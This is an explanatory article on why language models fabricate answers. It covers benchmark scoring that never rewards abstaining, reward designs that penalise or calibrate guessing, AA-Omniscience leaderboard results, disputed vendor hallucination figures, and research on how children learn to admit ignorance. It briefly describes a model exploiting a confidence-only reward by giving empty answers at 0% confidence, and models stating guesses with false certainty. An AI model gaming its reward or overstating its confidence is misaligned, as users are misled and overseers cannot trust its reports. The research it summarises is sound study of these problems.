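Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine used binary grading and gave no credit for abstaining. Eight of the ten came from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench, in which models fix faults in software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions.

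The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues conclude from this wording that an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer, but they didn't compare actual scores.

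The survey is small, and some of its tests have little to do with factual guessing. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, so "I don't know" would rarely be a sensible response. The survey also includes only one leaderboard from HELM, which has hundreds of other tests, some of which accept "I don't know". Still, the survey covers the tests that developers most often quoted when they released a model. A few well-known tests do penalise errors, including AA-Omniscience, which was released after the survey.

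Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but that can't replace a penalty for wrong answers. A model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score. Similarly, in an experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model trained only to state its confidence accurately soon began to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

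### What accuracy hides on SimpleQA

In their plain-language post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier models. The right-hand columns below apply the penalties from the previous table to their figures, per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
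|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 | −651 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 | −212 |

The older o4-mini ranks slightly above GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone. It answered 51 more questions per hundred, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

Neither model did well, though. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, so even with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it scores below a program that always abstains. But nobody had told either model about a penalty. The two models also differ in much more than their willingness to guess, so the comparison can't show what made one more cautious.

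In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues report a more controlled test of four models on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They added a check that compares two answers to the same question and abstains if they disagree. The check lowered plain accuracy but raised scores when the question stated a scoring rule that penalised errors.

Much of this result follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model is right with probability *p* on a given question and never makes the same mistake twice. Answering every time earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. With the check, the model gives a right answer only if both attempts are right, which happens with probability *p*², and it never gives a wrong one. The gain from the check is therefore

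$$p^2 - \bigl[p - L(1-p)\bigr] = (1-p)(L-p)$$

Binary grading doesn't penalize wrong answers (*L* is 0), so the check lowers the average score unless *p* is 0 or 1. With a penalty of 1 or more, the check never lowers the average score. If *p* is 0.4, for instance, the check cuts accuracy from 40% to 16%, but with a penalty of 1 it raises the average score from −0.20 to 0.16.

Real models sometimes repeat a mistake, but these four made varied enough mistakes for the check to be useful. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have discarded the check.

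### Training with a different reward

In their post, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but argue that evaluations give developers a reason to build models that guess. Developers might do so by choosing whichever version of a model scores best, or by training models with rewards that work like the evaluations.

In a pilot study for *KARL* (2026), training with binary rewards improved accuracy, even on kinds of tasks not covered in training, but the model stopped abstaining entirely and hallucinated at a high rate. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also found that training only for correctness gave significantly worse calibration than every alternative tested.

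Rewarding a model for expressing uncertainty makes it abstain more often. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, which rarely abstained even on questions it got wrong. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of facts about people and things, and on 27.5% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

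With that reward, a model could earn full marks by abstaining every time. According to the paper, Qwen didn't do so because keeping the answers it was confident about let it earn the reward with the smallest change in behaviour. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine how often a model abstains.

Fixed penalties have complications too. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes TruthRL, a method that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This should train the model to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold of 0.5, but only if that confidence matches its real chance of being right and training works perfectly. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty, which is impractical if every user wants a different threshold.

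Training can also blur the threshold by rescaling the rewards. TruthRL and similar methods produce a group of responses to each question, subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. The abstentions get an adjusted reward of 1.73 and the wrong answers get −0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9, because the division cancels the penalty's size. *KARL* points out that groups with no right answer dominate what the model learns about abstaining. In those groups, a heavier penalty doesn't push the model any harder toward abstaining.

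*Beyond Binary Rewards* raises the further concern that a model which learns to abstain on difficult questions may stop attempting them, and so miss the chance to improve. This could give developers a reason unrelated to leaderboards to prefer binary rewards, at least early in training.

### How far the incentive explains deployed assistants

These experiments make the incentive account more plausible, but they used small open models. For widely used assistants, nobody outside the companies that build them can say how much of the guessing comes from correctness rewards, how much from raters' preferences, and how much from pretraining. GPT-4's loss of calibration is poor evidence for the effect of benchmarks in particular, because its reinforcement learning used human feedback, which also reflects raters' preferences.

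GPT-5-thinking-mini is also evidence against the strong claim that binary grading forces developers to build models that guess. OpenAI released it while most leading benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining, yet it abstained on about half of SimpleQA and made about a third as many errors as o4-mini. Binary grading may still make developers less willing to release a cautious model, because such a model scores slightly lower on accuracy.

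New scoring rules would also not set a confidence threshold for everyday use. Test designers can state that each error loses 3 points, but people who ask an assistant for a case on airline liability rarely say how sure it should be before answering. The assistant, or the company that sets its instructions, has to choose a threshold for them, and a legal brief needs a much higher one than a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, and that this harm varies too much between uses for a benchmark to capture.

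Better benchmarks also wouldn't change what customers want. People may prefer a system that always answers, and a company whose assistant often declines could lose them to a competitor. This commercial objection has some merit, although the 52% abstention rate on SimpleQA exaggerates the problem, since most everyday questions are easier.

The evidence doesn't settle what users want. Raters in the datasets that Zhou and colleagues studied only modestly preferred plain text to hedged text, and they were comparing responses rather than choosing a product. In later rounds of the trivia game, participants scored points for relying on right answers and lost points for relying on wrong ones. When the system hedged only its wrong answers, they made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, where the system sometimes sounded certain when it was wrong, they made the right decision 76%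 of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time afterwards, even though its wording had become reliable.

People in the game could benefit from hedging because they found out after each question whether the answer was right. Someone who asks an assistant for references usually gets no such feedback. An answer with ten references looks more useful than one with six and an admission that the assistant knows of no others, and weeks may pass before anyone looks up the extra four.

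## How well current models judge when to answer

Kalai and colleagues found that the benchmarks they surveyed in mid-2025 gave almost no credit for abstaining. That November, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released a benchmark that does reward it, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One asks which type of error JavaScript gives for a certain operation, and another asks which Arkansas county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 court case.

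A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded ambiguous ones. The researchers tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure the set was hard enough. The results therefore show how models behave near the limits of their knowledge, and everyday questions would produce fewer errors.

The models answer without search. The prompt tells them to say clearly when they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". It doesn't mention a penalty for wrong answers or a confidence threshold, so each model has to judge how confident it should be before answering.

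A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of a ton of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units. An answer of "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. A response that admits ignorance but names two candidates counts as not attempted, even if one of them is right.

If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, the two main measures are

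$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a correctness threshold of 0.5. The hallucination rate is easier to misread because it leaves out the questions that the model got right. Suppose two models each answer 10 out of 100 questions wrongly. If the first model answers the other 90 correctly, its hallucination rate is 100%. If the second abstains on the other 90, its rate is 10%.

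Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis added new questions and removed the 600 it had already published, as well as those that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

### Knowing more without abstaining more

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The difference between the two figures implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong and about 9% were abstentions or partly correct answers. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among responses that weren't fully correct, is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

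At launch a year earlier, the best net score was 4.8. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The same arithmetic fills in the rows for some earlier models, all of them tested on the first version:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of full answers | Net score |
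|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 46% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 26% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% | 67 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, but it knew so little that more than half of its full answers (those the grader marked either right or wrong) were wrong. GPT-5 knew far more but guessed at nearly everything it didn't know. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis found GPT-5.5 the most accurate model on the test, but because it guessed so often, its net score was well below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led with 33.

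By about September, the leading net scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* were 44 for GPT-6 Astra and 43 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 both gave full answers to about 91% of their questions, but Fable 5.2 was right more often, on what is probably a harder set. Most of the rise from 4.8 to 67 therefore came from greater knowledge. The leading model now abstains less than the November 2025 leader did.

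### Gemini's change of habit

Google's newer models hallucinate much less than Gemini 3 Pro did. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon after the benchmark appeared, with a net score of 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. Its lead in accuracy was much larger than its lead in net score, and Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the difference to a hallucination rate of 88%. Less than a year later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. On version 1.1 of the benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon both have hallucination rates of about 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Carbon ranked first when it was released in late October. Fable 5.2 overtook it in November.

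Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes Carbon's rate as the lowest among models with an accuracy of at least 45%. Carbon's net score can't be above 64, the third-place score, so at that hallucination rate its accuracy can be at most about 66%. It therefore fails to answer between 34% and 55% of the questions correctly. It gives wrong answers to 4.2% of those, which is between 1.4% and 2.3% of all questions. Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers roughly five to nine times as often, but it also gives more right ones.

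Which of the two is better depends on the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 scores higher. Carbon overtakes it at a penalty between 1.2 and 3.5, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy. With a penalty of 9, which suits a correctness threshold of 90%, Fable 5.2 would score −29 and Carbon between 24 and 53. A lawyer would want at least that threshold for a case citation. But the prompt did not state such a penalty, and Fable 5.2 might abstain more if it did.

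A low hallucination rate on its own is easy to achieve. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%. A program that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of zero, and its net score of zero would have placed it fourth among the 36 models at launch.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.2 fails to answer 21 correctly, and it gives wrong answers to 12 of those instead of abstaining, so its rate is 57%. If it correctly answered one of the questions it abstained on, the rate would be 12 out of 20, or 60%. Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on this test has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. The extra right answer would lower Fable 5.2's combined score on these two parts from 10.04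 points to 10.00. Still, the index gives developers a reason to care how often their models guess wrong, which most leaderboards did not do in 2025.

### Two figures of 4.2%

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 with a hallucination rate of 4.2%. This figure isn't comparable to the 4.2% that Voss gives for Carbon, which comes from AA-Omniscience and covers only questions that Carbon failed to get right. OpenAI's figure comes from an internal benchmark. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told *Fortune* that the model's technical documentation barely describes the benchmark and omits even the number of test items. Outsiders can't tell how hard the questions are, or whether an abstention counts for or against the model.

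The figure also changed between versions of the announcement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies. Astra's rate was 4.2% in the early copies, 2% in one from 5:20 that afternoon, and 4.2% again by the following evening. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the particular run, and that its corrections were meant to give the best estimate for the model that users get.

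Without the number of test items, nobody outside OpenAI can judge how much of the change is due to chance. With 500 items, Astra's two rates would mean 21 and 10 errors, and two runs of the same model could plausibly differ by that much. With 5,000 items, they would mean 210 and 100 errors, a difference far too large to be chance. Both models' rates fell together and then returned to exactly their earlier values, which looks more like a switch between two sets of results, or two ways of scoring, than random variation.

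Other published hallucination rates measure different tasks. Voss quotes a leaderboard from the company Vectara on which Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinates in 3.3% of summaries and GPT-5.4 in 7%. A model that summarises a document is given the facts, so these figures are weak evidence of how it behaves when it must rely on memory.

Some of the spread comes from misreading the hallucination rate. Voss writes that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", but that is at least 1.8 times its actual share of wrong answers on the test. In the same article, Voss writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinates on roughly 22% of questions, but 22% is the hallucination rate Artificial Analysis gave for a version of that model, so it also excludes every question the model answered correctly. This mistake greatly exaggerates the problem for strong models. Fable 5.2's 57% would suggest that the model is usually wrong, when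 87% of its full answers are right.

### Confidence in words and percentages

Instead of either answering or abstaining, a model could give its best answer with an estimate of its confidence. The reader could then decide what to do with a reference that has a 60% chance of being right. Researchers usually get this estimate by asking the model for it. Those who use the standard prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, for example, request an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. Others give the model a fixed list of phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", and assign each phrase a range of percentages.

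Models' stated confidence tends to be far too high on hard questions. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced Humanity's Last Exam and found calibration errors above 70 percentage points in every model they tested. Those models got fewer than one question in ten right, but their stated confidence was mostly close to certainty. Leng and colleagues' experiments with reward models suggest that preference training is one cause, because it pushed stated confidence towards the top of the scale.

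Studies from 2025 disagree about whether reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, recognize their own uncertainty along the way. Yoon, Kim and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their calibration improved as the chain of reasoning went on, and it got worse when the researchers removed the passages in which a model backtracked or tried another approach. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning.

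In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested often reported confidence above 85% even when they were wrong, and that deeper reasoning made them more overconfident. Having the models review their own reasoning for weak points improved calibration in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with models that don't reason, while Mei and colleagues varied how much a reasoning model reasons. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart and still be badly overconfident. Extra reasoning can help by turning up a contradiction, or hurt by producing a longer argument for the first guess, which the model then treats as support. It seems more likely to hurt when the model is trying to recall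 something like a half-remembered page number, because there is little to reason about.

Reasoning also appears to make models worse at declining to answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets of questions that have no good answer, for instance because they rest on a false premise or leave out essential information. A request for a paper that doesn't exist is the same kind of question. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written prompt helped but didn't solve the problem.

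### Rewarding honest percentages

Damani and colleagues tried to train overconfidence away in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model reasons, gives an answer and then states its confidence *q* as a number between 0 and 1. The reward combines correctness with a penalty for a misleading number:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade rain forecasts. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

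If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states its confidence as *q*, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*². This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating the true probability that its answer is right. The average reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

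The model from the last section, which gave volume 30 a 60% chance and volume 29 a 40% chance, would earn these rewards on average:

| Response | Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Volume 30 | 100% | 0.20 |
| Volume 30 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Volume 29 | 40% | 0.16 |
| No answer | 0% | 0 |

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, the best average score is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. An empty answer with 0% confidence would score as well as a correct answer with 100% confidence, and better than any honest guess. This explains why the model that Damani and colleagues trained only on confidence ended up giving empty answers.

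Damani and colleagues' proof that the combined reward favours both accuracy and calibration requires a bounded penalty, such as the Brier score. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining also rewards honest percentages, but it has no upper limit. With that penalty, a guess with a 20% chance of being right, honestly labelled as 20%, would earn −0.30 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

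In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, training for correctness alone gave an expected calibration error of about 37 percentage points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Training with the combined reward gave an error of about 3 points, with almost the same accuracy. On kinds of question that were not in the training data, training for correctness alone made calibration worse, while the combined reward improved it. When the model attempted the same question several times, giving more weight to attempts with higher stated confidence improved accuracy.

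A model trained in this way still doesn't abstain. Its average reward is *p*², which is above zero even for a wild guess, so it does best by always answering and stating low confidence when it is guessing. The user, or the software around the model, has to discard answers below a chosen threshold. Unlike Reinforced Hesitation, this lets one model serve users with different thresholds, but it doesn't help a reader who copies a reference and ignores the "20%" beside it.

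It is also unclear how well the result carries over to references. HotpotQA questions have short answers that a program can mark as right or wrong during training. A developer who wanted accurate confidence percentages for citations would need to check millions of citations against a catalogue and decide how to score a citation that gives the wrong page range for a real article.

### From short questions to long documents

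AA-Omniscience contains few citations by design. Jackson and colleagues excluded questions that depend on a particular source, such as those about publishing details or page numbers. They made an exception for law, where knowing the subject includes knowing specific provisions. One law question asks for the name of a 2020 case on damages for breach of contract, but a model can get full marks for the name without knowing where the decision was printed.

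The scores don't predict how often models invent citations in a related task either. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 have hallucination rates of about 4% and 57% on AA-Omniscience, yet each invented only one section in Akarajaradwong and colleagues' test on Thai statutes. A test with obscure journal articles might well show a difference between the two models.

The length of a text also affects how a model can abstain. A legal brief has no obvious place for "I don't know", unlike the answer to a short question. A model that is unsure of a case in the middle of an argument has to rewrite the paragraph without it or insert a warning that the lawyer will then have to remove. Tests with one-line answers don't require either, so a model that abstains well on them may not do so in a brief.

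Errors also add up over a long document. An assistant that gets 98% of its citations right, with independent errors, has a 45% chance of including at least one false citation in a brief with 30 of them. Artificial Analysis runs a test that accounts for this, based on 120 legal tasks from the company Harvey. Since version 1.1, work with even one material hallucination gets no credit. But the judges look for hallucinations by comparing the work with documents supplied for the task, so a good score shows that a model can stick to those documents but doesn't show whether it can tell which cases it remembers correctly.

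## How children learn language and learn to say "I don't know"

Children usually start saying "I don't know" around their second birthday, after hearing a tiny fraction of the language in a model's training data. They also learn words together with the things those words refer to, and they talk with people who respond. Critics often use these differences between children and language models to explain why the models make things up. The differences are real, but most of the evidence about them concerns grammar and word meanings, and much less concerns how anyone comes to know whether a book or a court case exists.

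### How much language a child hears

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that the people around a child say at most about a million words a month. In homes with little talk, it is closer to 100,000. Someone who reads two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year.

In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on amounts of text closer to these. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) gives the limits for its two main tracks as 10 million and 100 million words. The totals compare as follows:

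| Learner | Amount of language |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old in a home with little talk | 6 million words |
| Five-year-old in a very talkative home | 60 million words |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million words |
| BabyLM entry, smaller track | under 10 million words |
| BabyLM entry, larger track | under 100 million words |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion tokens |
| Llama 3.1 405B | over 15 trillion tokens |

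Even allowing for tokens being shorter than words, Llama was trained on around 200,000 times as many words as the five-year-old in the talkative home had heard. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, says a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Frank's upper rate, a person would hear about 1.1 trillion words in that time.

For grammar, Frank (2023) now looks too pessimistic in writing that models trained on human-sized amounts of text produce incoherent continuations at best. Warstadt and colleagues, who ran the first round of the BabyLM competition, reported that on its language tests the best entries outscored some models trained on trillions of words. The competition is now in its fourth round, and in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a new track that adds Dutch and Chinese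 to English.

Training on less text would not stop models from fabricating citations, though, and would probably make fabrication more common. A learner can pick up grammar from 60 million words because the same constructions recur constantly. The page range of Shannon's article may not appear in those words at all, and even an efficient learner can't recover a number it never saw. A model trained on only as many words as a child hears would have seen very few complete references. If it learned to write reference lists anyway, it would have to invent most of their contents. People manage with so little reading because they don't try to memorize references.

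### Words and things

Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) makes the best-known argument that text alone is not enough to learn meaning. They define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to convey, and argue that a system that sees only the words can't learn that link. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to reply in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

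The example is outdated in one respect, since text contains many descriptions of bears and sticks, and current assistants answer such requests sensibly. But the argument describes a fabricated citation well, as a string with the form of a reference that refers to nothing.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a neural network could learn by associating words with sights. They used recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained the network on 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking hours, with 37,500 transcribed utterances. Training pushed the network to form similar internal representations of a video frame and the words spoken at that moment.

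The researchers then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's surroundings. It chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they shuffled the training data so that the words no longer matched what the child was seeing, the network scored 26.7%. The original network scored 34.7% on pictures of single objects against a white background, which looked quite unlike the child's home. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7% on the first test and 99.4% on the second.

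Associating words with sights can therefore teach some meanings from very little data, at least in familiar surroundings. But according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, entrants have struggled to combine vision and language in a language model that learns efficiently.

Grounding of this sort does little to prevent invented references. A child can see a ball, but the evidence that an article exists is a catalogue entry or the article itself, and both are text. GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained on images and sound as well as text, still invented references in Linardon and colleagues' test.

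### People who answer back

Children also take part in conversations. Frank points out that adults often simplify their speech to a child, and that the child can steer the exchange, while a model in pretraining predicts text addressed to someone else and can't interrupt. Training on conversations alone doesn't seem to make up the difference. According to the full title of *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), reinforcement learning inspired by child development isn't enough either.

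In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported on the speech of three American children. They found that parents approved or corrected what a child said mainly according to whether it was true, rather than whether it was grammatical. Brown joked that children trained this way usually become adults who speak grammatically but not especially truthfully. Later research found that parents also often rephrase a child's ungrammatical sentences, which gives the child some indirect correction of grammar.

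When a child names the wrong building, someone who can see it corrects them within seconds. Pretraining has no such step, so a false title that a model might have written is never corrected.

### Asking for help before they can talk

Infants show signs of noticing that they don't know something before they can say so. *I don't know but I know who to ask* (2020) describes 12-month-olds as seeking information from knowledgeable adults. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, tested whether older infants ask for help specifically when they would otherwise get something wrong.

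The study included 80 infants aged about 20 months. On most trials, an infant watched a researcher hide a toy under one of two boxes. A curtain then hid the boxes for 3 to 12 seconds. After that, the infant pointed to a box to get the toy. On other trials, the researcher hid the toy behind the curtain, so the infant could only guess. Half of the infants had learned in practice trials that they could look at their parent, who would push the right box forward. The other half had not learned this, and their parents didn't respond.

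When they pointed to a box, infants who could ask for help chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 56% for infants who couldn't. Those who could ask did so more often after a longer wait or when they hadn't seen where the toy went. Their higher accuracy came from giving fewer wrong answers. Both groups were right on about the same share of all trials, so binary grading would have given them about the same score.

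Of the 40 infants who could ask, 14 never did, and these 14 were right no more often than the infants without the option. The researchers tested another 51 infants but left them out of the analysis, 21 of them because they didn't point to a box in the practice trials.

The experiment also made asking worthwhile, because a parent's help produced the toy every time, while pointing produced it about six times in ten. An infant who cared only about the toy should have asked on every trial, and two did. The others presumably preferred to answer for themselves when they thought they remembered, which makes their choices informative. To ask for help, they needed both a sense of their own uncertainty and a parent who rewarded them for showing it.

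Outside the laboratory, toddlers seek information or help from their caregivers about five times an hour, according to *Growing Communicators*. Children start to show that they don't know something with gestures a little before they say it in words. *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* describes a study in which researchers recorded 64 American children every four months from 14 to 42 months of age. By 22 months, a fifth had turned up their palms to signal ignorance, and by 42 months almost half had. Spoken statements such as "I don't know" appeared between 22 and 26 months and then quickly became more common.

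These early statements seem to be about knowledge and not just a way of refusing to answer. *'I Don't Know'* analysed the speech of two English-speaking children and one Mandarin-speaking child up to the age of three. All three used "know" and "not know" to claim, question or deny knowledge, mostly about the current topic of conversation.

Saying "I don't know" accurately takes longer to learn. Three-year-olds can report that they know something or have no idea, but children have trouble with partial ignorance until school age. Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, varied how much 3- and 4-year-olds knew about the contents of a box. The children tended to judge their own ignorance correctly when deciding whether to tell another person what was inside, but they overestimated their knowledge when asked outright whether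 they knew.

That gap looks a little like the one in language models, whose hidden states can indicate that an answer is doubtful even when the model states it confidently. The two gaps may have different causes, but the one in children weakens the idea that honest reports of ignorance come naturally to people. A half-remembered citation is a case of partial ignorance, the kind that children take longest to learn to report.

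### Which speakers children believe

Children also learn to judge what other people know. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, ran three experiments with 119 preschoolers. In the first, as described in *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009), children watched a film in which one stranger named three familiar objects correctly and another got all three wrong. The two then gave different names for an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds preferred the name from the speaker who had been right, while three-year-olds showed no preference. When the less reliable speaker instead said they didn't know the familiar names, both age groups preferred the speaker who knew them.

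Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, made the speakers easier to tell apart, by referring to them by the colours of their shirts, and had them name four familiar objects. An inaccurate speaker might call a spoon a duck. They also varied how often each speaker was right:

| Accuracy of the two speakers | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
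|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | Trusted the better speaker | Trusted the better speaker |
| 100% and 25% | Trusted the better speaker | Trusted the better speaker |
| 75% and 0% | No clear preference | Trusted the better speaker |
| 75% and 25% | No clear preference | Trusted the better speaker |

The younger children appeared to distrust anyone who had made even one mistake, which doesn't help them choose between two speakers who have both made some. The older children compared how often each speaker was wrong. These are small studies (the first experiment had 41 children), but the age difference fits Koenig and Harris's earlier result.

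Preschoolers are easier to fool when they can't compare one informant with another. Ronfard and Lane (2016) note that 3- and 4-year-olds tend to go along with a single inaccurate informant. Children find spoken claims especially persuasive. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* describes an experiment in which 3-year-olds kept looking for a sticker where an adult falsely said it was, while other 3-year-olds soon learned to ignore an arrow that pointed to the wrong place.

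Confidence and informativeness also sway children. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, found that 96 four- and five-year-olds generally preferred a confident speaker to a hesitant one. When the confident speaker had been wrong before and the hesitant one right, older children relied more on past accuracy. In a study of 225 children aged 4 to 11, Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, had one speaker say things like "a dibleur is a dibleur", which must be true, and another say things like "a dibleur is a bird". Children as young as four preferred to learn from the second speaker, even though nobody had established that the claims were accurate. They changed their minds only when the claims were clearly wrong. Adults who rate an assistant's answers may similarly prefer a specific reference to an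 admission of ignorance.

Selective trust protects children from other people's mistakes. Pretraining has only a rough equivalent. Developers filter out some poor sources, but the penalty treats tokens from reliable and unreliable pages the same. Better judgement about sources would therefore help with popular misconceptions, which models pick up from text. It would help much less with fabricated citations, because most of them weren't copied from an unreliable source. The lower bound on errors that Kalai and colleagues proved holds even if every statement in the training data is true.

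### Chomsky, Piantadosi and the truth-seeking child

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a March 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull criticized language models by contrasting them with children. They argue that a child can build a grammar from very little data because human biology restricts which grammars are possible. In their view, a language model has no such restriction and relies on statistical patterns in enormous amounts of text, so it should learn languages that humans can't learn as easily as real ones. They extend the argument to knowledge, saying that a good explanation rules out what can't be the case, while a machine that deals only in probabilities can learn that the earth is flat as easily as that it is round.

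Steven Piantadosi replied the same month in *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language*, arguing that models have acquired complex syntax without built-in grammatical rules, which linguists in Chomsky's tradition had considered impossible. The models learn from far more text than a child gets, but the BabyLM results suggest that they can still learn much of the grammar from a human-scale amount.

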